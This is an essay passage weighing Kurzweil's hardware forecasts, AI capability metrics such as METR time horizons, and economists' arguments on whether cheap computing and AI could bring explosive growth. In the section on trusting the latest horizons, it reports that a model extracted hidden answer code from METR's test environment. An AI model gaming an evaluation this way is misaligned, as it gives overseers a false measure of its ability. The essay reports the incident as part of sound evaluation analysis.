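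This is roughly right. On Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), Kurzweil said the latest point on his chart was 135 billion calculations per second for one dollar. That is 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, short of 10¹⁶ by a factor of 74. If the original projection was in 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation reduces that factor to about 50. In a TED talk that year, transcribed by The Singju Post, he mentioned a new Nvidia chip that managed half a trillion calculations per second per dollar. That is still short by a factor of 20, a year after the later of his two dates.

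The 2024 book reports that price-performance rose 11,200-fold after 2005, while Kurzweil's old formula required about 220,000-fold by 2023. This difference explains a factor of 20 in the shortfall, and it arose because price-performance doubled every sixteen months instead of every twelve. The remaining factor of four was already there in 2005, since dividing 135 billion by 11,200 gives a level for that year about a quarter of what the formula gives.

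Kurzweil's other projections have the same problem. According to a timeline in the German magazine Computerwoche, $1,000 would buy a thousand brains' worth of computing by 2030. The table starts from his actual figure for 2023 and applies two growth rates, his own doubling every sixteen months and Epoch AI's 49 per cent a year.

| Calculations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's date | At a doubling every 16 months | At 49% a year |
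|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | around 2020 | 2031 | 2034 |
| 10¹⁷ | early 2030s | 2036 | 2040 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2030 | 2045 | 2051 |
| 10²⁶ | mid-2040s | 2076 | 2092 |

If the hardware he projected for the early 2030s arrives on time, the date falls in the early 2070s, a few years before 2076.

Kurzweil later made his most ambitious projection in the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), where he said that computation per dollar had risen a billionfold since his student days and would do so again in the next 25 years. A billionfold increase by 2034 requires 30 doublings, or one every ten months. At one doubling every sixteen months, the gain by then will be about 440,000-fold, which is still enormous but about 2,300 times smaller than he forecast.

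*Halfway to the Singularity* is too pessimistic about the future, though. It gives 10¹⁹ for $1,000 as the most one might expect by 2045, and 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ as much more likely. Price-performance would reach 10¹⁹ if Kurzweil's current rate continued, and about 10¹⁸ at Epoch AI's rate. It would reach only 10¹⁶ if it doubled about every three and a half years, as it did in AI Impacts' 2017 estimate, but AI chips have since improved about twice as fast.

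Kurzweil told Science Friday that he was "right on that track". But he also said that matching a human took about a trillion calculations per second, one ten-thousandth of his 2005 estimate. If he meant a trillion in total, $8 worth of hardware was enough by 2023. If he meant a trillion per dollar, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁵ calculations per second, still only a tenth of the 2005 estimate. He may have been speaking loosely, but hardware is on schedule for his 2029 prediction only because he has lowered the requirement.

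The shortfall in price-performance has held back AI less than one might expect, because AI companies are not limited to $1,000 computers and have made up the difference by spending far more.

### Better chips or bigger budgets

The growth in training computation is roughly the growth in performance per dollar multiplied by the growth in spending. Training computation grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold, so spending must grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.4-fold. Fivefold growth is 2.32 doublings, of which cheaper computing supplies 0.58 and higher spending 1.75, so about a quarter of the growth comes from hardware and three-quarters from spending. If performance per dollar grows at the low or high end of Epoch AI's range instead of 49 per cent a year, the hardware share is 19 or 31 per cent.

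Chip sales show nearly the same split between higher spending and better performance per dollar. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold, from $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold. The computing power sold in a quarter therefore rose about 40-fold, or just over five doublings, and about a quarter of those doublings came from better performance per dollar.

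The calculation probably slightly understates technology's share of the growth. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones gets the same score for both. Measures of training computation count each operation equally, however many bits it uses. If developers moved from 16 bits to 8 over four years, they would gain an extra quarter of a doubling a year without spending more, and technology's share of the growth would rise to about 36 per cent. Reducing the time chips stand idle has a similar effect, but lengthening training runs does not, because longer runs cost more.

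Spending cannot keep rising at this rate for long. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and spending rises 3.4-fold a year, the equivalent run would cost nearly $40 billion in 2029 and over $400 billion in 2031. By 2036 it would cost more than the world produces in a year. Long before then, spending growth would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy. Training computation would then grow mostly at the pace of hardware improvement, doubling about every 20 months instead of every five months.

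Growth in spending is weaker evidence for the singularity thesis than improvement in chips, because the law of accelerating returns depends on better tools, and buying ten times as many chips of the same design does not require any. Spending can also fall within a year if investors change their minds, while the knowledge of how to make better chips remains.

Kurzweil could reply that spending was always part of his second feedback loop, and that manufacturers usually get better at making something as they make more of it. He would have a point, since Nvidia could hardly have afforded to develop each new generation of chips without customers for the previous one. An AI model is also no less capable because its training was expensive. Spending can therefore explain a good deal of what AI can do now, even though it is a poor guide to how fast computing will grow in the 2030s.

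### Eighteen times the research effort

Improving chips has required more and more spending on research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb estimated how much research it took to maintain Moore's law. They divided companies' spending on semiconductor research by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014, it took about 18 times as many effective researchers as in the early 1970s to achieve the same percentage growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

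This is strong evidence against Kurzweil's basic model of computing, which leaves out research effort. Engineers in 2014 had far better computers than engineers in 1971, yet the industry needed 18 times the research effort to keep growth at about the same rate. His version that includes spending fits the evidence no better, because under it 18 times the effort should have made growth far faster.

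Chipmakers did increase their research effort, however, and Moore's law continued. An 18-fold rise over 43 years is about 7 per cent a year, which a fast-growing industry can sustain. Customers who want cheaper computing have no reason to mind how many researchers it took. But chip research cannot forever grow faster than the economy and the supply of able engineers. Spending on AI training faces the same limit and will reach it sooner. This leaves aside whether AI could take over some of the research.

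The decline also depends on how one measures improvement. Bloom and his colleagues use percentage growth, but 40 per cent growth adds far more transistors to a modern chip than it did to one from 1971. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, a unit of research achieved well over 100,000 times as much at the end of the period as at the start. Percentage growth is still the right measure for testing Kurzweil, because he claims that it is constant or rising, but it does not show that chip researchers became worse at their jobs.

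### Shortages in 2026

Memory chips have been scarce in 2026, mainly because AI data centres need so many of them, and the long fall in their price has reversed for now. It is less clear whether the price-performance of AI chips has also worsened. Epoch AI's data end in the last quarter of 2025 and hold each chip's dollar price constant, except for the H100 and H200, so they would miss most price rises on existing models.

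Memory would have to become extremely expensive to undo several years of progress. If memory makes up a quarter of an AI chip's price and doubles in price, the chip costs 25 per cent more, which cancels about seven months of improvement at 49 per cent a year. Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, would have to cost 2.3 times as much before it was no better value than an H100 in 2025.

The average performance per dollar of the chips sold can also fall without any chip becoming more expensive. It fell by about 6 per cent in the second quarter of 2023, even though the H100 became slightly better value, because buyers shifted to the H100 from chips that offered more computing for the money. A similar fall in 2026 would therefore not necessarily mean that the technology had stopped improving.

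The supply of electricity limits computing growth more than its price does. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so running it constantly for five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $3,000, compared with a purchase price of $26,000 in 2025. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total cost by only about a tenth. Getting enough power to a new data centre is harder, because grid connections and power stations take years to build. A company with plenty of money but a fixed supply of electricity can add computing only as fast as chips become more efficient. Power shortages are therefore more likely to slow the part of the growth that comes from spending, and price-performance charts based on purchase prices would not show this slowdown.

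## How much does each doubling of computing buy?

In many fields, equal improvements have needed ever larger amounts of computing. Felten illustrated this in another post for Princeton's CITP in January 2018, by plotting the Elo ratings of chess programs from the 1980s onwards. Elo measures playing strength, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Computers and chess algorithms both improved exponentially over those three decades, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line, by about 50 points a year.

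Felten thought this weakened Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Designing better machines might be like chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brings only linear growth in its ability to design others. In his formula, intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time T it is roughly T log T, so between T = 100 and T = 1,000 it increases about 15-fold, not much more than the tenfold increase that linear growth would give. Felten found this very plausible but accepted that nobody knows whether designing machines is like playing chess.

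### Beyond chess

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, looked for the same pattern in five fields: chess programs, Go programs, American temperature forecasts, protein-folding predictions and BP's offshore oil exploration. They collected figures on computing power and performance in each field, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. This assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount to performance.

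| Field | Measure | Gain from ten times the computing | Gain from each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Elo rating | 242 points | 73 points |
| Go programs | Elo rating | 246 points | 74 points |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error | 0.33°F less | 0.10°F less |
| Protein folding | Match with the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 2.0 points |
| BP's offshore exploration | Share of wells that succeed | 43 percentage points | 13 percentage points |

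A chess program with twice the computing power should score about 60 per cent against the original version. A doubling improves a three-day temperature forecast by a tenth of a degree, too little for anyone to notice. But the small gains added up as the US weather agency, NOAA, increased its computing power nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error of its three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017.

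Falling prices made this affordable. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after six or seven years, and the forecasts improve by another third of a degree. If the price stopped falling, the next third of a degree would need a computer that cost ten times as much, and the one after that a hundred times as much. Thompson and colleagues expect progress in many fields to slow for this reason as Moore's law fades.

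Results like these also support the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely on growth assumptions they have not adequately supported.

### Why the next step costs more

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each player has ten moves to choose from, looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions, and looking six moves ahead means checking a million. Each extra move multiplies the number of positions by ten. If each extra move also adds about the same number of Elo points to the program's rating, exponential growth in computing produces linear growth in the rating.

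Weather models divide the atmosphere into a grid. Halving the spacing in all three dimensions gives eight times as many cells. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts reduced its spacing from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016. If computing grows in proportion to the number of cells, that takes almost 13,000 times as much computing. A spacing of 1 kilometre, with a more detailed model of the atmosphere, would take another 2,000 times as much. According to the fitted line, that increase would reduce the error of a three-day forecast by 1.1°F.

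The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially. Suppose, for illustration, that errors double every two days and that halving the initial error takes eight times the computing. Forecasting two days further ahead then takes eight times as much computing, four days takes 64 times as much, and six days takes 512 times as much. More computing can't remove errors in the measurements themselves. Forecasters deal with chaos partly by running the model many times from slightly different starting points, which can multiply the computing needed by another 50 to 100.

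The size of the search tree doesn't fully explain the figures for games. After one move by each side there are 400 possible positions in chess and more than 130,000 in Go, so looking ahead takes far more computing in Go. Yet ten times the computing adds almost the same number of Elo points in both. Go programmers must have found ways to avoid searching most of the tree. One came in 2006, when programs began to explore sample lines of play instead of trying to search everything.

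### How much of the gain came from computing

Computing power accounts for between 49 and 94 per cent of the variation in performance in the five fields. Better algorithms arrived during the same years as faster machines, so these percentages may include some of the algorithms' effect. Thompson and colleagues cite a test of a modern chess program on a 1994 desktop computer. The program would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion, years before IBM's Deep Blue, which needed a supercomputer to reach that level.

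Thompson and colleagues give a good reason to think that computing and performance didn't merely rise together, which is that engineers in these fields run experiments. Before paying for a faster machine, for instance, NOAA can let a calculation run for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the table.

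The size of the effect is less certain. When the researchers compared changes from one observation to the next instead of long trends, the gain for chess fell from 242 points to 93, and the gain for oil from 43 percentage points to 22. For weather, the effect was clear only in three-day forecasts. This test may be too strict, because programmers can take years to make full use of new hardware.

The oil figure is the least believable. BP's computing power grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At 43 points for each tenfold increase, that would add 228 percentage points to a success rate that cannot exceed 100%. The calculation avoids this impossible result by assuming that the success rate also falls by 14 points a year as companies use up the easy sites. These two large effects largely cancel, so they are very difficult to estimate separately, especially from one company. The researchers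 had meant to include Chevron, ExxonMobil and Total but didn't have good enough data.

For protein folding, they found usable figures in only five of about 200 papers. Two of the five were on DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which used new methods as well as more computing. In a supplement, they looked at Rosetta@home, a project that had applied different amounts of computing to the same method. They report gains of 3 to 8 per cent for each tenfold increase in computing, but their regression table implies only 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. If the table is right, most of the 6.7 points came from better methods.

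A new method can also suddenly change the resources needed for a result. In 2025 the European weather centre began to run an AI model alongside its physics-based one. The AI model learned from decades of past weather, does better on many measures and uses about a thousandth of the energy for each forecast. A line fitted to earlier forecasts would not have predicted this. The change gives some support to Kurzweil's view that new methods take over when old ones become too expensive to improve.

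### Is a straight line really linear?

Some of Felten's readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten conceded that the mathematics was correct. He described a scale called ExpElo, made by exponentiating Elo ratings. ExpElo gives the same predictions as Elo but compares players by the ratio of their ratings instead of the difference.

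The odds of winning illustrate this. Against an equal opponent, a player expects to win one point for every point lost. With a lead of 100 Elo points, the player expects to win 1.78, with a lead of 200, 3.16, and with a lead of 400, ten. Equal steps in Elo multiply the odds by a constant, so a program that gains 50 Elo points a year improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially, by a third every year. Thompson and colleagues' figure for chess means that ten times the computing multiplies the odds by four, so returns still diminish, but the decline looks much milder.

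Felten's formula for self-improving machines changes in the same way. He calculated that intelligence would grow like T log T, which is barely faster than a straight line. Exponentiating this gives Tᵀ, which eventually outgrows any exponential curve. Whether the same machines show an intelligence explosion therefore depends on the scale used to measure them.

Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before anyone used it to argue about the Singularity. The US Chess Federation also divides its players into classes 200 points wide. Their established use of Elo is a fair reason to think that he did not choose the scale to suit his conclusion, but a convenient way of sorting human players does not necessarily measure intelligence. One reader argued that chess results only show who is better than whom, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten accepted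 that this was arguably true of chess, but replied that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the share of pictures that an image-recognition system gets wrong.

Temperature forecasts also have a natural measure, because an error of zero degrees means a perfect forecast. Thompson and colleagues fitted a straight line, in which ten times the computing reduces the error by a fixed number of degrees, and a power law, in which it reduces the error by a fixed percentage, about 8 per cent for three-day forecasts. The power law fitted almost as well, so the data don't establish which curve is right. The straight line can't continue forever, because it eventually predicts errors below zero.

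Comparing percentage growth makes no sense for Elo ratings, because adding 1,000 points to every player's rating would greatly reduce a program's percentage growth without changing any predictions.

Chess performance has a ceiling on either scale. Felten cited an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600. The best programs were then rated 3,400 to 3,500, and Felten expected progress to stop within a few years. Thompson and colleagues give a rating of 3,547 for the leading program in July 2021, though ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable.

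### An index and a clock

AI researchers now have a similar pair of scales. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year.

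METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time human experts need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. More recently it has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

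The straight line and the doublings describe much the same progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam notes a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent reliability. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or about every four months. By this rule, a rise in the index from 150 to 164 is equivalent to a sevenfold increase in the length of task a machine can complete, though it sounds less dramatic.

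These figures also give a rough estimate of how much AI performance comes with each doubling of computing. The computation used to train the largest models grows fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. Each doubling came with about 2.6 index points before reasoning models and about six afterwards. Most of that increase presumably came from the new method rather than from training computation, which was already growing at that rate. Reasoning models also use more computing each time they answer, which training figures leave out. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of test results has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR is confident faster growth in computing isn't the cause.

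METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it chose an exponential curve because this fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did.

### How far to trust the latest horizons

METR warned on the same page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). How long people need for each task is also quite uncertain. In March METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this might shorten the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out anything from zero to 60 per cent. If horizons double every four months, a 30 per cent cut represents only about two months of progress.

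Cheating caused a worse problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts, so the figure was not a dependable measure of its ability.

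METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America reports that exponential progress continued on some tasks, but models were weaker at those that needed judgement. The models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff marked these and considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

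Naam thinks the choice of tasks is only part of the problem. He uses internal records from AI companies, where models succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for faulty tools and for ambiguous or impossible requests. Horizons estimated from index scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, while ordinary work often involves other people and knowledge that nobody has written down.

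A 33-fold gap is only five doublings, or less than two years at the recent pace. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because the horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend predicted. If so, benchmark trends, whether linear or exponential, are not a reliable guide to useful work. But researchers probably give better models harder or vaguer tasks, which would make progress look slower than it is. To find out whether the gap is really widening, someone would have to test each new model on the same real tasks.

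### Which scale tracks value?

Felten observed that a ten-billionfold improvement in computing had not made people ten billion times happier, because they don't value computing for its own sake. He also told a reader that people could make unlimited copies of near-perfect chess programs but had little reason to, since more copies would hardly change human life. Quadrupling a program's odds of winning is impressive, but it makes no difference to a person who already loses every game to a chess program on a phone.

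Time horizons are closer to something people value, because a machine that completes a two-hour task saves twice as much work as one that completes a one-hour task. But not every doubling of the horizon is twice as valuable as the last. METR points out that 1,000 separate one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. An accountant whose longest task takes a day gains little when the horizon goes from 50 hours to 100. A company that wants a machine to run a month-long project may gain nothing until the horizon is long enough, and then a great deal at once.

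Pay isn't a reliable measure of difficulty, either. In January METR (2026) found it puzzling that job prices in SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's test of paid freelance programming jobs, didn't correlate with a model's success rate. METR also found that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer than for software. It put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

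A hundredfold difference in a machine's ability at two kinds of work is less than seven doublings on a logarithmic scale. If both abilities double every four months, the weaker one is a little over two years behind. For an employer who needs the work done this year, that gap determines whether the machine can do the job. The logarithmic scale is therefore better for forecasting, while a list of the jobs a machine can do is better for judging what it is worth now.

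### What a given level of performance costs

Reaching the same performance for less money is also progress, though a chart of the best scores doesn't show it. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (fragments of words) generated by GPT-4. In July 2024 it charged 60 cents for a million tokens from GPT-4o mini, which scores 127 on Epoch AI's index to GPT-4's 126. The price of a token at roughly the same performance had fallen a hundredfold in 16 months.

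Better chips can explain only a small part of this. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, released in July 2024, scores about 115, slightly above Falcon-180B. Falcon-180B is 22 times larger and was released less than a year earlier. The difference in score is within the margin of error, but the smaller model is at least comparable. Since the computing needed to produce a token is roughly proportional to a model's size, the smaller model needs only about a twentieth as much computing per token.

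Researchers disagree about how far the price of a completed task has fallen. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before answering. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the model writes twenty times as many, the answer costs twice as much. The user also pays for failed attempts.

GDPx, a test released by the research firm SemiAnalysis in November 2026, shows how much failed attempts can add to the cost of a success. It consists of long tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored only 12 per cent. The table uses scores and average costs from the Turkish site Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. The cost per success is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate.

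| Model | Tasks completed | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | $51.41 | $428 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | $16.29 | $149 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | $53.99 | $562 |

The last column assumes that it costs the user nothing to recognise a successful attempt, which is unlikely for a chip design. SemiAnalysis thinks that safety filters lowered the scores of Claude and GPT-6, since GPT-6 Astra comes first when the three most affected fields are left out. The results show that two models with similar scores can differ threefold in cost, but one set of results can't show whether completed tasks are getting cheaper. No model completed any of the legal tasks, so a lower price per token would have made those attempts cheaper without producing any successes.

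## When would cheaper computing stop adding to economic growth?

Cheaper computing would stop adding to growth if people responded to each fall in price by buying only a little more of it, because its share of their spending would keep shrinking. If they bought a great deal more, computing would make up a rising share of the economy and growth would speed up. Quiggin's 2005 argument is about the boundary between these outcomes, which he called a knife-edge.

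### The knife-edge

Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is ε, the quantity is Q = kP^(−ε), where P is the price and k is a constant. Spending is price times quantity, or kP^(1−ε). As the price falls, spending falls if ε is below 1, stays the same if ε is exactly 1, and rises if ε is above 1.

Suppose an economy spends 3 per cent of its income on computing, and the price of computing halves every two years for twenty years, falling by a factor of 1,024. Spending on computing would fall by a factor of 32, the square root of 1,024, if the elasticity were 0.5, and rise by the same factor if it were 1.5.

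Kling estimates the effect on growth by multiplying the productivity growth of computers by their share. If the price of computing halves every two years, computing improves by about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously. With a 3 per cent share, this adds about one percentage point a year to growth.

| Elasticity | Computing bought after 20 years | Spending on computing | Share of the economy | Yearly contribution to growth by then | Total gain over 20 years |
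|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 1/32 | 0.1% | 0.03 points | 6% |
| 0.9 | 512 times | half | 1.5% | 0.5 points | 16% |
| 1.0 | 1,024 times | unchanged | 3% | 1 point | 23% |
| 1.1 | 2,048 times | double | 6% | 2 points | 34% |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times | 32 times | 50% | 17 points | 270% |

The table assumes that spending on everything else stays constant, that computing keeps getting cheaper at the same pace, and that the elasticity never changes. The last assumption can't hold forever if the elasticity is well above one. Someone with a fixed income who spent 3 per cent of it on computing, then increased that spending 32-fold, would have only 4 per cent left for food, housing and everything else.

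Quiggin expected that if the elasticity was below one, growth in the whole economy would nearly stop, because productivity growth outside computing had been slowing for decades. Growth would continue at about 3 per cent a year, as it had for the previous couple of decades, only if the elasticity was very close to one.

Growth can stay ordinary for a generation even if the elasticity isn't exactly one. Over twenty years, computing's share of the economy would only halve at an elasticity of 0.9 or double at 1.1. After sixty years at 1.1, however, computing would make up a fifth of the economy and add about seven percentage points to annual growth.

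Quiggin uses communications as an example of a sector with fast productivity growth. He says its productivity grew by 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades, then by 70 per cent a year from about 1990, as people went from 2,400-baud modems to megabit broadband in fifteen years. If megabit broadband means one million bits a second, speeds grew by about 50 per cent a year. Growth of 70 per cent a year would require almost seven million bits a second. Both rates are above the 41 per cent a year of Moore's law.

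### Why the elasticity may stay near one

Quiggin suggested that most problems might eventually become like weather forecasting, where steady improvement takes exponentially more computing. He thought this might keep the elasticity near one, but admitted he hadn't yet worked it through.

Suppose a forecasting agency values every tenfold increase in computing equally. The value of C units of computing is then a ln C, where a is a constant, and one more unit is worth a/C. The agency keeps buying until the next unit is worth only its price, P, so a/C = P and its total spending, PC, is always a. The price elasticity of demand is therefore exactly one. If each tenfold increase is worth $2.3 million a year, the agency will spend $1 million a year on computing, whatever the price.

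The result changes if the value of computing follows another curve. If value rises as a power of computing, C^b with b between 0 and 1, the elasticity is 1/(1 − b), which is above one. For example, it is 1.5 if each doubling of computing makes the results 26 per cent more valuable. If the value approaches a ceiling, the elasticity is below one. In Thompson and colleagues' alternative curve for temperature forecasts, ten times the computing removes about 8 per cent of the error, which gives an elasticity of about 0.97 if each degree of error costs the same. The choice of scale therefore matters here, as it did when chess progress looked linear on one scale and exponential on another, but here the relevant scale is monetary value.

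One of Quiggin's readers thought he had cause and effect backwards. In the reader's view, if computers can take over almost everything, they will, and economists will then measure a high elasticity. The reader also argued that a knife-edge balance needn't depend on luck. If someone rests a golf club across two blades and slowly slides the blades together, the club slips first on one and then on the other until it balances at its centre of gravity, which nobody had to find in advance. The analogy doesn't show what would push the economy back towards an elasticity of one.

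Another reader suggested that people need time to find uses for cheap computing. Digital phones required factories and networks that weren't ready until long after the necessary chips existed, and a digital camera was of little use without a computer, cheap storage and email. If so, the elasticity will be lower over a year than over twenty years. This reader couldn't believe the elasticity would ever fall below one, because computers could improve almost anything people do.

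A third reader thought that demand moves in jumps. Digital cameras sold in huge numbers once they became better value than film, and after that, further improvements in chips mattered much less. The overall elasticity would depend on how many uses were about to cross such a threshold. In 2005 the reader could think of few problems waiting for faster computation, and knew of no AI technique that would become human-like on a machine 5,000 times as fast. Language models have since used far more computing than that, along with new methods, so it is hard to judge from existing uses how much computing people will eventually want.

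*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) explains ordinary growth without assuming a finely balanced elasticity. Its model economy has a slow mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits returns on investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits investment. Hanson estimated that the world might switch to the fast mode in about a century and a half.

In his review, Quiggin calls the Singularity science fiction, but he doesn't claim to know how fast the economy will grow and doesn't rule out growth faster than any in history. He adds that even a small chance of such growth would make a big difference to expected returns on investment. For example, a 95 per cent chance of 3 per cent growth and a 5 per cent chance of 70 per cent growth average out at more than 6 per cent. An investor who expects 3 per cent growth could still reasonably take the chance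 of 70 per cent growth into account.

### Slow tasks and weak links

Below an elasticity of one, the parts of the economy where productivity grows slowest increasingly determine how fast the whole economy grows. Quiggin credits the economist William Baumol with making this point about services in the 1960s. When factories become more productive they can pay more, and barbers' wages have to rise too or people will stop becoming barbers. Since a haircut takes as long as ever, it becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying haircuts, more of their money and more of the workforce go to work where productivity improves least.

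Suppose people always want one gadget with every haircut, and half the workforce makes gadgets while the other half cuts hair. Gadget workers become twice as productive every decade, while barbers' productivity stays the same. To keep the numbers of gadgets and haircuts equal, two-thirds of workers have to be barbers after ten years, four-fifths after twenty and eight-ninths after thirty. Output per worker rises by 33 per cent in the first decade, 20 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third. Output per worker can never more than double, however productive gadget workers become.

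The same arithmetic applies inside a computer, where engineers call it Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job becomes instantaneous and the rest is unchanged, the whole job runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast. One reader of Quiggin's post had a company that sold image-processing software to printers. The reader said the company's work had doubled in speed about once a decade, because memory and disks hadn't kept up with processors.

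The Stanford economist Jones (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an article from the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Jones compares the economy to a chain whose strength depends on its weakest link. Machines may improve very quickly at some tasks, but output still depends on the tasks done by humans, who improve slowly. American income per person has grown steadily for 150 years, at about 2 per cent a year. Electricity, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that time, so even a very important technology needn't raise the growth rate.

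Weak links may only delay faster growth, though. Jones thinks growth could exceed 5 per cent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all of them. In Amdahl's formula, making 90 per cent of the work instantaneous raises output up to tenfold, and increasing that share to 99 per cent raises output up to tenfold again. So the gains may look disappointing for decades and then become enormous as machines take over the last few tasks. Jones has been an employee of Anthropic since the end of June 2026, but his article was already in proofs when the company approached him.

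Some work may stay slow because customers want a person to do it. In *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas describes a "relational sector" of goods and services whose value comes partly from human involvement. Patel doubts that this sector could be a large part of an economy in which machines build the factories and do the research. But its share of total spending depends on prices as well as quantities. If everything else becomes nearly free, people may spend most of their income on the few things that remain scarce.

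That would reduce measured growth without necessarily making anyone worse off. A dancer who performs a ballet in half the time is not twice as productive, because the audience doesn't want a faster performance. Relational goods are therefore a poor example of a bottleneck. A shortage of nurses or electricity is a better one, because it prevents people from getting something they want.

### Double-digit growth

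In October 2026, after reading a discussion between the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, Quiggin realised that he had already sketched the relevant analysis in an old review. He found the review with the help of AI and was surprised to see that he had written it in 2005. The discussion was very probably Moll and Imas (2026), *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, which answers "Probably not".

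Moll and Imas expect AI's capabilities to explode, but they think economic growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely in the next ten to fifteen years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They don't rule out growth above 10 per cent in theory. In a textbook model where machines can replace workers, labour stops being a bottleneck, and a few ordinary-looking parameter values are enough to produce explosive growth.

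On one account, explosive economic growth requires five things at once. Automation must be fast and reach the whole economy. People must keep spending heavily on whatever becomes automated. Somebody must be able to buy the extra output, and firms must invest to produce it. Cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. AI must automate research well enough to make technology itself grow explosively.

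The second condition is close to Quiggin's requirement that the elasticity exceed one. It fails if spending moves to messy jobs that machines can't do, to relational goods, or to scarce physical inputs such as land. His argument covers only part of theirs, because slow automation could stall growth even if demand for computing were very elastic.

Requiring all five makes double-digit growth look improbable. If each independently had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be only 17 per cent. But they are probably not independent, because AI that automated research would also help to automate other work. The chance of all five holding could therefore be considerably higher.

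Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in fifteen years before guessing a growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per cent. This helps because most people can picture being twice as rich more easily than they can picture 4.7 per cent growth. Moll and Imas have also bet that American output per person will grow by less than 15 per cent in every year through 2033.

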